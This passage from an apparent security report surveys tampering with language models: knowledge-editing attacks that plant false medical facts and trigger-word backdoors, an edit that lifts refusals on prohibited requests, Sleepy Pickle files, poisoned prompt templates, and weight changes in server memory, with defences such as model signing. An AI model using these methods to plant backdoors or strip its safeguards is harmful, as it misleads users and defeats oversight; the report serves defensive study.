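This finding is in tension with the same paper's claim that editing attacks are highly stealthy. The claim is based on four general tests of Llama 3, whose scores barely changed after a single edit. When ROME was used to insert a piece of misinformation, the score fell from 62.4 to 61.1 percent on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and from 35.8 to 35.2 percent on factual questions, and stayed at about 99.6 percent on school math and 85 percent on logical inference. Two of the starting scores are strange.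 The BoolQ score is about what a model would get by answering "yes" to every question, and the math score is well above the roughly 80 percent that Meta reported for its instruction-tuned version of the model. Even if all four scores are right, these tests can miss a change that a bias test would find.

The four tests also gave similar results after edits meant to correct a model's mistakes, so an operator could not use them to distinguish harmful edits from well-meant ones.

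### False medical facts

In October 2024, Han, Nebelung and colleagues reported in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that they had planted 1,025 false biomedical statements in language models. One statement claimed that insulin treats low blood sugar, when it actually treats high blood sugar. The models had 6 to 8 billion weights and were Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-J and Meditron, a version of Llama 2 trained further on medical text.

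The researchers used ROME's rank-one formula to change a single matrix, about 1.1 percent of a model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped write 5,125 test prompts. A doctor checked 50 of the entries and found 47 consistent with the intended false statement, two nearly consistent and one inconsistent.

After the edits, the false answers became much more probable, even when the prompts were reworded, and the models included them in longer texts. GPT-J, for example, described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. The falsehoods also persisted after the subject changed mid-conversation. Perplexity stayed the same, but this does not show that the models' other medical answers were still correct.

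In an experiment closer to a practical test, Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the United States medical licensing exam and used them to edit Llama 3. The edited model gave a different answer from the original on 36 percent of the questions. This figure is hard to interpret because a different answer may not be the one the attacker wanted, or even a wrong one. Without a comparison with harmless edits, it is also unclear how much of the change came from the false content and how much from the disruption caused by editing itself.

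The researchers used the same technique to weaken the model's refusals. They linked requests for harmful material to an agreeable opening phrase, which raised the success rate on a set of prohibited requests from 2 to 58 percent.

Han and colleagues suggest comparing a hash of the weights with one from the official source. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this at scale in medicine and that their results may not apply to models with more than 10 billion weights.

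### Backdoors from 15 examples

PoisonGPT needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the edited fact gets the false answer. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that knowledge editing can also plant a backdoor with very little data.

A trigger has to work in many different sentences, but its key varies with the words around it. BadEdit therefore takes several keys from 15 examples that contain the trigger and links them to the attacker's answer. It also includes the same examples without the trigger to preserve normal answers. It edits three neighboring layers.

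The trigger was the meaningless word "tq". In one test, it made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J give Hungarian as any person's native language more than 99.8 percent of the time. In another, it made the models label film reviews as negative 100 percent of the time. The edit took two minutes for GPT-2 XL and just over six for GPT-J. An older method, which retrained GPT-2 XL on 67,349 examples, took more than two hours to reach a similar success rate and did much more damage to unrelated answers.

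The edit hardly changed GPT-2 XL's scores on prompts without the trigger. When the prompt included worked examples, the model classified 86.1 percent of reviews correctly both before and after the edit. Its score on a reading comprehension test fell from 44.5 to 44.3 percent.

Even after Li and colleagues retrained the models on the full set of clean film reviews, the backdoor trigger still worked every time in GPT-2 XL and 89 percent of the time in GPT-J. A company that downloads an edited model and trains it on its own data may therefore fail to remove the backdoor. But both models are old and small, and a nonsense-word trigger is easy to preserve because clean training data never contains it.

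Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEGen*, applied a similar method to two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Baichuan2 7B. They replaced the odd trigger word with one chosen to fit naturally into the user's instruction. When the trigger was present, Llama 2 completed the task and added planted text, such as a passage about terrorism. The edits used 5 to 30 examples and took from 37 seconds to about four minutes. Without the trigger, the planted text appeared in at most 1.4 percent of answers.

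MEGen was less reliable than its summary suggests. The trigger worked almost every time when Llama 2 judged film reviews, but on factual questions its success rate fell from 94 percent to 63 percent when the number of editing examples was raised to 30. It almost always failed when the task was to find people's names in a text, although it worked for places and organizations. In Baichuan2, an edit with only five examples lowered accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 89.9 to 70.75 percent, which an operator who ran that test would notice. Further training on film reviews restored the accuracy, but the backdoor still worked 96 percent of the time.

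### Failed inferences and changed neighbors

If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would also be in Italy, and visitors from Paris would have to cross a border to see it. A model that had really absorbed the first claim would draw the other conclusions. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, tested this with multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine the edited fact with others. They also checked how often the model kept its previous answers to questions that the edit should not have affected. With ROME, they found:

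| Model | Gives the planted answer | Keeps its other answers | Multi-hop questions answered in line with the edit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.1% | 41.7% | 15.6% → 21.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 50.3% | 21.5% → 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% → 18.3% |

The model almost always gave the planted answer when the researchers asked for it directly. It rarely used that answer in multi-hop reasoning, even though the scoring gave credit if any one of several rewordings of a question worked. Follow-up questions would often get answers that contradicted the planted one.

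The middle column is worse for an attacker. At least half of the answers that should have stayed the same changed, except in Mistral, where nearly half did. Mao and colleagues nevertheless say malicious editing largely preserves a model's general abilities. They base this on the same four tests that Chen and colleagues used, and their results for planted bias repeat the earlier paper's figures exactly, so they don't independently confirm them. General tests also don't measure what neighbor questions do, so a model can keep its average math score even when its answers about subjects close to the edit have changed.

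Their paper also reports successful attacks on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Those attacks put false information in the prompt and did not change the weights, so they are not evidence that editing such models' weights would work equally well. The paper calls DeepSeek-R1 closed-source, although anyone can download its weights.

### Collapse after one edit or many

Occasionally, a single ROME edit ruins a model. Earlier researchers found that this can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for studying edits, compares one such case with two normal ones. In the failed edit, the size of the weight change and the denominator in ROME's formula, (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, were both outside their normal range by a factor of about 1,000. If the denominator is far too small, the weight change becomes far too large. The subject of the PoisonGPT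 edit was several words long and came after "The", so it met neither condition.

Damage from many edits is harder to avoid. *ManiEdit* (2026) tests 500 edits in a row on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using free text instead of short statements. With two older methods, AnyEdit and RECT, accuracy on three language tests fell to nearly zero after 100 edits. Guessing would score about half on these two-choice tests, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. With a third method, MOSE, accuracy was nearly zero by 500 edits. The paper's own method kept accuracy close to its original level.

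*FisherEdit* (2026) shows milder losses for RECT. Both RECT and another method, AlphaEdit, lowered scores on programming and on difficult science questions. With FisherEdit's own method, perplexity rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, while the other methods raised it more. The two studies used different kinds of edits, which may explain why RECT collapsed in one and only declined in the other. Both comparisons come from developers promoting a new method.

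Researchers do not agree on why the damage spreads. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a layer's output varies a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure the effect of an edit in direction k as

R_k = √n·|c_k| / σ_k

where c_k is how far the edit moves the output in that direction, and σ_k/√n is how much the output normally varies there across n sample inputs. If R_k is greater than 1, the edit outweighs the normal signal. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, σ_k is about 4,900 in the strongest direction and 0.00004 in the weakest. A shift of the same size is therefore more than 100 million times larger, relative to the normal signal, in the weakest direction.

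A large relative change in the weak directions may not matter, because the model may not use anything they carry. Ren and colleagues say they do not assume those directions are meaningful. Their stronger evidence comes from experiments, in which methods that edit weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities. A simple system that looked up the new facts in an external text did better than all of these methods under every condition tested.

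Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, instead attribute the collapse to disruption of the strongest directions, though they studied directions in the weight matrices and not in a layer's output. They found that repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions as general abilities decline. Protecting them preserved much of a model's ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Both explanations could be partly right, since they describe different parts of the calculation.

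Edits to newer models can fail in other ways. *CRANE* (2026) examines models that accept images and write out their reasoning before they answer. Editing methods that changed the weights deeply enough to work on reworded questions also broke the format of the reasoning, while methods that made no deep changes failed on those questions. The models also reasoned about contradictions between the new fact and their other knowledge, whereas older models accepted them. This might help a user spot a planted falsehood, but *CRANE* studies how to update models, not attacks.

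Most of the direct evidence still comes from small models. The Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models in the 2026 experiments date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion weights. None of these experiments shows how cleanly an edit would work in the much larger models that now lead the field.

### The dispute over legitimate editing

Most research on knowledge editing has a harmless purpose. Editing can correct outdated facts and mistakes without the expense of retraining a large model to fix a few answers. It can also help remove sensitive personal data. Meng and colleagues add that correcting a model directly saves energy and that learning how to do it makes models easier to understand.

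In *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that the same methods pose serious safety risks. The software is free and comes with examples that someone with little programming experience can adapt. One method, MEND, can edit ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights in under seven seconds, once its helper network has been trained. Model repositories let people upload altered models without proving how they made them, and few governments or companies pay attention to malicious edits. Users who see a wrong answer are likely to dismiss it as an ordinary AI mistake.

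Youssef and colleagues also respond to three objections, one of which is that editing damages models too much to be useful to attackers. They reply that newer versions of ROME avoid the collapse after single edits, and that other methods seem to have fewer side effects. Later results from Ren and colleagues suggest that this reply is too optimistic about editing in general. But an attacker may need only one edit, while a company that wants to keep a model up to date may need thousands. Damage that builds up over hundreds of edits is therefore a bigger obstacle to legitimate use than to an attack like PoisonGPT.

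Another objection is that most people use commercial services such as ChatGPT, whose weights outsiders cannot edit. Youssef and colleagues point out that journalists and organizations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that their readers or customers may see the results without knowing which model produced them. An employee with access to a commercial model's weights could also edit them.

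The last objection is that language models already contain errors and biases, so editing adds nothing new. They answer that common methods of detecting misinformation and bias look for broad patterns, which a single planted error might not create. This is convincing for an isolated false fact but less so for planted stereotypes, because Chen and colleagues found that one biased edit raised bias across several categories.

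Looking up facts in an external text works well enough to weaken the case for editing weights to keep a model current. An operator can inspect the text, correct it and restore an earlier version more easily than with a matrix of millions of numbers. Lookup does not replace every use of editing, though, because adding a document does not remove a person's private data from the weights.

Youssef and colleagues want verification instead of a ban. Repositories would check that an uploaded model results from the training its publisher describes, which goes further than signing the file. They also suggest research into models that break when edited without a private key, and badges for publishers who declare their edits. Because the badges would be voluntary, they would help honest publishers explain their changes but would not stop someone from uploading a model like PoisonGPT without disclosing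 the edit.

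## Tampered model files and the signing of models

Hugging Face hosted PoisonGPT, a model altered to give a false answer about the Moon landing, as an ordinary model file. This kind of attack requires no faulty memory chips and no access to the victim's computer, and one altered file can affect everyone who downloads it. The main defenses are file formats that keep out malicious programs and digital signatures that let users check where a file came from.

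### What a model file contains

A "model file" is often a folder of several files. The weights take up nearly all the space. A configuration file gives the number of layers, the length of the vectors and other dimensions that the loading program needs. The tokenizer's vocabulary is in another file. Chat models also come with a prompt template, a pattern that wraps the user's message before the model processes it. The template marks where each speaker's turn begins and can add standing instructions that the user never sees. Some folders also contain Python code, mostly for models with an unusual design.

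An attacker can change a model's answers without changing its weights. For example, if the attacker swaps two words in the tokenizer's vocabulary, each will appear in the model's output where the other should. Checking only the weights therefore does not show that a model will behave as its publisher intended.

Pickle, the oldest of the three common formats, is Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can include calls to other functions. Loading the file can run arbitrary code, as The Hacker News (2024) explains. PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, relied on pickle for years. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has accepted only a limited set of instructions by default, but users can turn this restriction off.

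Safetensors files contain no code, only the weights and a header that lists the name, number format, dimensions and position of each matrix. The loading program checks that the header and the data fit together, but it cannot tell whether a weight has been altered. In the 16-bit format described earlier, 0.5 is 3800 in hexadecimal and −0.5 is B800. Changing that one digit leaves the header, file size and layout unchanged, so the file loads normally. An edited model like PoisonGPT would also pass these checks.

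The GGUF format packs the weights, configuration, tokenizer and usually the prompt template into one file. The file contains no Python code, but the template is a short program in the Jinja language, which the loading software has to run safely. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for loading GGUF files, let a malicious template run arbitrary code.

| Format | Contents | Can loading run code? | Does the format reveal false weights? |
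|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Python objects and instructions for rebuilding them | Yes, unless the loading program restricts it | No |
| Safetensors | A header and the weights | Not by design | No |
| GGUF | Weights, configuration, tokenizer and usually a template | Not by design, but the software must restrict the template | No |

### Sleepy Pickle

In June 2024, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* how code in a pickle file can alter the model that comes with it. The technique, called Sleepy Pickle, targets the people who later use the model, whereas earlier pickle attacks targeted the organization that loaded the file.

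In a Sleepy Pickle attack, the file contains a working model and a small added program. When someone loads the file, the program runs and changes the model in memory. It can alter the weights or tamper with the model's inputs and outputs instead. Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models* describes a demonstration in which the altered model advised users with the flu to drink bleach. Trail of Bits made that change with ROME, the editing method used to create PoisonGPT.

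GBHackers' *Sleepy Pickle Exploit Let Attackers Exploit ML Models And Attack End-Users* reports that the technique leaves no traces on disk. This is true of the altered weights, which exist only in memory, and the weights stored in the file might all match the originals. But the file also contains the added program, so its hash differs from the publisher's. A user without the publisher's hash could easily miss the program, because it may be a tiny fraction of a very large file.

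Each time it runs, the added code can also either alter the model or leave it unchanged. A tester and a customer could therefore load the same file and get different models, which is impossible if the false weights are in the file itself.

Trail of Bits noted that isolating the loading program, limiting its privileges and filtering its network traffic can protect the computer and the data on it. These measures do not protect the model's answers, because the isolated program still runs the altered model. Switching to Safetensors would block Sleepy Pickle, but an attacker could instead edit the weights before publishing them.

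### The NemoClaw flaw

NemoClaw is open-source NVIDIA software that runs AI agents in a sandbox, which restricts the files, network connections and processes they can reach. NVIDIA released it in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw. The program Ollama can run the agent's model on the user's own computer.

In August 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw (CVE-2026-65105). According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*, one visit to a malicious website could give an attacker full control of the local model server. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* traces the flaw to the way NemoClaw connected its sandbox to the host computer's network. An attacker with that control could plant hidden instructions in the model's prompt template, where they would remain for later conversations.

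NSFOCUS rates the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10 and found no reports of real attacks by the time of disclosure. Oasis told NVIDIA about the flaw before publishing, and NVIDIA has since fixed it, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

The attack that NSFOCUS describes changes the model's template, although headlines refer to a poisoned model. A hash of the weights would therefore stay the same, and checking a signature at download would not help because the change comes later. To detect it, the user would have to recheck the whole stored model, including its template, with a program that the attacker did not control.

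### Names that change hands

PoisonGPT relied on users overlooking a missing letter in the publisher's name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack that uses the correct name. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. After a publisher deleted its account, someone else could register the same name and upload a different model to the old address. Any program that still used the address would then download the new owner's file.

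Unit 42 registered some abandoned names itself and found that two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, still offered models under those names in their catalogs. When the researchers deployed the models, the services ran the substituted files, which contained code that gave the researchers access to the environment where the models ran. Google has since begun scanning its catalog daily for models whose publishers have disappeared.

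The same substitution would work with a file that contained tampered weights but no malicious code, and a scan for malicious code would not detect it. A developer can prevent the substitution by requesting an exact version of a model, identified by a hash, instead of whatever is currently at the address. This protects existing software, but a new user still has to find out which version is genuine.

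### How hashes and signatures work

The common hash function SHA-256 reduces a file of any length to a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An attacker who tried altered files at random until one matched the original's hash would need about 2^256 (roughly 10^77) attempts.

A hash is useful only if the user gets it from a trustworthy place. Someone who can replace a model on a web page can usually also replace the hash next to it. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but they can't use that key to produce new signatures.

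A small example with RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows how signing works. Suppose the public key is (33, 3), the private key is 7 and the file's hash is 4.

1. The publisher raises the hash to the power of the private key, which gives 4^7 = 16,384. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, and this is the signature.
2. The user downloads the file and the signature, and hashes the file again.
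3. The user raises the signature to the power of 3, which gives 16^3 = 4,096. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the hash, so the signature is valid.

If someone alters the file so that its hash is 5, the last step still gives 4 and the check fails. A valid signature for 5 would be 14, but calculating it requires the private key. Anyone can work out the private key in this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more that nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

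Many newer systems use elliptic curves, which give the same protection with shorter keys. The private key is a number d. The public key is a point Q on a curve, which the publisher calculates by adding together d copies of a fixed point G, written Q = dG. Computers can calculate Q from d quickly, but recovering d from Q is extremely slow. On the widely used curve P-256, the best publicly known method takes about 2^128 steps. The security of both kinds of signature depends on a mathematical problem remaining hard to solve.

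### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard way to sign models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

A model can consist of many files, so the signature covers a list of them called a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the manifest gives each file's path and hash. The publisher signs the manifest. The user's program then verifies the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares their hashes with those in the manifest. A change to the configuration, tokenizer or template makes the check fail, as a changed weight does, provided the publisher included those files. The method works with any file format, including pickle.

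The signature shows only that someone with a particular private key signed the manifest. The user also needs to know whose key it is. OpenSSF lists several ways to establish this with OMS, including ordinary key pairs, self-signed certificates and Sigstore, a free signing service. With an ordinary key pair or a self-signed certificate, no outside organization vouches for the publisher, so the user has to obtain the public key or certificate through a channel that an attacker could not have altered.

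With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and the account provider confirms the login. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links the account to a newly made key. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes, and the publisher's software discards the private key after signing, so nobody can steal it later. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where a publisher can look for signatures it did not make.

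To verify such a model, the user must specify the account that should have signed it and the provider that runs the login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a command that takes both, along with the model and the signature. If users copy the expected account name from the page where they found the model, an impostor can put its own account name there and pass the check. Users need to get the name from a separate source, such as the publisher's official website.

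### Who signs and who checks in 2026

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that it and its partners built OMS into NGC and Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models. It describes the Kaggle work as an experiment in making signing easier for publishers.

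In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) issued a guide to signing models, with separate advice for producers and consumers. Its case study is NVIDIA, and HiddenLayer also uses NVIDIA's NGC as its example of a hub that has adopted the standard. The repeated use of NVIDIA suggests that few other companies had a comparable program to describe, although publishers may sign models without announcing it.

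A signature on a model file protects users only if someone checks it, and users normally have to run the check as a separate step before loading the model. No public figures seem to exist for the share of downloads that users verify.

Low adoption also makes a missing signature hard to interpret. An unsigned model presented as an NVIDIA model from NGC should raise suspicion, since NVIDIA says it signs all its models there. If a small research group's model is unsigned, the group probably just doesn't use signatures. EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021, four years before OMS existed, so a missing OMS signature would have given no one a reason to suspect PoisonGPT.

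### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who signed a model and that the files have not changed since, but the model may have been compromised before it was signed. An employee might have edited the weights, or an attacker might have tampered with the training data. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT from its own account, and every check against that account would have passed.

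OpenSSF acknowledges that users of today's model repositories have no indication that an uploaded model is the one its developers meant to train. Signing the upload would not solve this by itself. If developers also signed the training data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model, an investigator could later find where a change was introduced. HiddenLayer describes the signing standard as "building towards" traceable origins, so that work is still incomplete. Even complete records would depend on the honesty of whoever made the first entry.

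A signature also does not make a file safe to open. If a publisher unknowingly signs a pickle file that contains malicious code, the signature is valid and the code still runs. Users therefore need to scan signed pickle files or refuse to load them.

Many people who run models at home download a compressed GGUF version that a volunteer made from the publisher's files. Compression changes nearly every stored number, so the publisher's signature cannot cover the new file. The volunteer can sign it, but users then have to trust the volunteer. Users could instead download the signed original, verify it and convert it themselves.

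If a publisher finds a planted falsehood in a model and releases a corrected version, the signature on the old version remains valid. An attacker could then offer the old files under the new version's name, and they would pass the check unless the user also compared the version with a current list from the publisher.

Finally, a signature on the files does not cover changes to the weights after loading.

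### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The findings cast doubt on the mathematics behind many signatures. Because the weaknesses are mathematical, a software patch to one product cannot remove them.

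Anthropic and OpenAI said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Post-quantum methods use different mathematics, originally chosen to resist future quantum computers. CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* confirms that neither company has named the affected algorithms. Both companies are also withholding their methods.

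Outside experts have tried to infer the answer from advice that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on December 2. The NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods and to look for several older ones. These include elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, such as P-256, and the signature family that contains Ed25519, another popular 256-bit method. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. He thinks RSA and P-384 might serve as a temporary substitute.

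Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA had already recommended P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so it would probably have written much the same list without any new discovery. He adds that the public wording cannot show whether there was one.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes a detail that Hurst's explanation does not fully cover. The NSA allows 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it but makes no such exception for P-256, which NIST estimates is stronger, at about the level of 3,072-bit RSA. Garrett admits that the reason may be harmless, since the NSA may not know of any equipment that supports P-256 but not P-384.

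The browser makers' response somewhat supports the more worrying reading. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. Garrett points out that Chrome will still accept P-256 keys in individual websites' certificates, which suggests that breaking one still takes substantial resources. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, goes further than Valsorda. In a post included in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), he says he received a briefing and advises people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves.

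P-256 is the best-supported suspect, then, but nobody outside the companies, the government and the people they have briefed can confirm it.

Model signing uses P-256. As of 2025, Sigstore's standard software created a P-256 key for each signature, and the OMS software accepted P-256, P-384 and P-521 from publishers who supplied their own keys. If Valsorda is right, many signatures on models use a weakened method. In the worst case, someone who could recover a private key from a public one could sign an altered model in the publisher's name. No public report describes a forged model signature, and the resources needed to make one are unknown.

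Nothing in the disclosures points to a weakness in SHA-256, so a user who verified a model before December and stored its hash safely can still recognize the same files later, even if the signature can no longer be trusted. Publishers could sign again with P-384 as a temporary measure, or with the post-quantum method ML-DSA once their tools support it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic published a separate result the same week that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, though without a practical attack. Valsorda calls that result entirely theoretical and still recommends moving to ML-DSA as soon as possible.

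Adding a new signature does not remove the risk from the old one. Hurst warns that anyone whose software still trusts an old certificate authority remains exposed to forged certificates from it, even after adding a new authority. Verification software for signed models would likewise have to stop accepting the weak keys, and users would be protected only after installing that update.

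## The Eclypsium demonstration of weights changed after loading

On October 29, 2026, the hardware security company Eclypsium published a demonstration in which researchers changed a model's weights in memory after the model had loaded. Eclypsium partnered with NVIDIA on the work, according to its announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026).

### Two altered answers

In one example, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights, and the model then gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care immediately. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's coverage, calls the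 increase in the invasion probability significant.

Neither article gives the model's name, the number of weights the researchers changed, or the probability of an invasion before and after the change, so readers cannot tell from them whether the change was sparse, low-rank or local, or how it affected the model's other answers. The chest-pain result is also hard to judge from one example, since language models sometimes give bad medical advice without tampering.

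Even so, the demonstration changed a chosen answer, which none of the Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards did. Sleepy Pickle also altered a model in memory, but it needed a malicious file, whereas Eclypsium's attack works on a model that the operator loaded from a genuine file.

The Taiwan example may have been the easier of the two, because shifting an uncertain forecast takes a much smaller change in score than shifting a settled fact. Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no" to a question about the future and gives "yes" a probability of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Raising the score of "yes" by about 1.4 multiplies those odds by about four, which brings the probability to about 50 percent. For comparison, *TFL* had to close a gap of 9 between the scores of "George" and "John" before a model would name the wrong first president. A false forecast is also harder to catch, because nobody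 can look up the right answer.

Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes a passage from Eclypsium's report about another possible target, models that write software. A subtle change could make such a model choose an unsafe software component or weaken a program's checks on security certificates. The passage describes a possibility, not a result of the demonstration.

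### From a verified file to running weights

A signature or hash check examines the file, but the model's answers depend on the copy of the weights in memory. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this an "integrity gap". Any component with enough privilege can change the copy in memory after the file has passed the check.

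The gap extends beyond the main weights. The report also lists system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task). Changing either could alter the model's answers without changing any of the main weights.

Several parts of an ordinary server can reach the memory, and each has a legitimate reason to do so:

| Component | Ordinary job |
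|---|---|
| Operating system and hypervisor | Divide memory among programs and virtual machines |
| GPU driver | Copies data to the graphics card and manages its memory |
| Firmware | Starts the hardware and configures it before the operating system loads |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off |
| Attached devices, such as a data processing unit (DPU) | Move data between the network or storage and main memory |

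According to Geller, the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. An intruder who controls the host has the same power over the weights as one who took over the host through a fault in graphics memory. Security teams pay less attention to management controllers and attached devices, partly because software running on the host cannot easily inspect them.

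Reloading the model from a verified file would undo Eclypsium's change, as it does after a Rowhammer attack, but an attacker who still controlled the management controller or the attached device could make the change again. Reinstalling the server's operating system does not necessarily remove the attacker, because the controller and the device each have their own processor and software.

### The access the attack needs

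Kalaycı reports that the attacker must first gain access to a DPU or a BMC, and that certain protections must be off. A DPU is a network card with its own processor and operating system, which takes over tasks such as encryption from the main processor. With that access, an attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The figure of less than a minute presumably covers only the change itself, not gaining access.

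Other research shows that such access is difficult but realistic. In the conference talk *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael showed that they could bypass the protection meant to let only approved software start on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. They then used the DPU to attack its host's memory. Their work also came from Eclypsium, so it is not independent support. But NVIDIA disclosed a separate BlueField-3 flaw in July 2026, which Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* lists with a severity of 9.0 out of 10.

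Management controllers also have a poor security record. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware and nine working exploits. In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo and other manufacturers. Its scans found about 86,000 controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. That count covers servers of every kind, not just those used for AI, and an attacker can't necessarily break into every controller that is reachable.

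### NVIDIA's reply and the outside experts

An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block these paths. The two companies seem to agree about the technology, since Eclypsium's attack worked with protections off. Kalaycı reports Eclypsium's view that the protections' effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. How many operators have them on and set up correctly is an open question.

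One such protection is the IOMMU. It is off by default, as Schneier on Security noted, but NVIDIA advises operators to turn it on. The IOMMU restricts attached devices but not the operating system, which decides what the IOMMU allows. NVIDIA's reply therefore addresses an attack from a DPU well, but it addresses the other attacks in the table less well.

NVIDIA also pointed to a new security platform, which 何 says is meant to guard against hardware attacks and keep AI agents under control. It is probably the software that NVIDIA released on September 28. ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) links that software to incidents that AI companies had revealed in the preceding months. Those incidents mostly involved agents that misbehaved without any change to their weights.

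Eclypsium first shared its research with CNN, where Lyngaas (2026) reported it in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. CNN asked two independent hardware security experts to review the findings, and both considered them credible and worth taking seriously. Neither 何 nor Kalaycı names the experts or reports that they repeated the attack. Their opinion is stronger evidence that the attack is possible, which few specialists would doubt, than that it has any particular effect on a model. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

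Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a service that checks the hardware and firmware of AI servers. It says that leading AI cloud providers use the service. It also has a business tie to its partner, NVIDIA, whose program for startups it joined in December 2025, according to a press release (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA has mixed interests, since it made the platform that the researchers attacked, which gives it a reason to play down the danger, but it also sells hardware with the main defense built in.

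### Confidential computing

Encryption cannot yet protect the weights at all times, because they have to be decrypted before the model can answer. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Anthropic concludes in a paper on confidential inference that they are not yet practical at the scale and speed that large models need.

Confidential computing limits where that happens. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which usually holds a complete virtual machine. It encrypts the area's data on the way to the memory chips, decrypts it on the way back, and blocks other software and ordinary devices from reading or changing it. A graphics card that supports the feature similarly blocks outside access to its own memory, and the processor and the card encrypt what they send each other. NVIDIA introduced this feature with the H100 generation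 of data-center cards, so the A6000 workstation cards in the Rowhammer studies do not have it.

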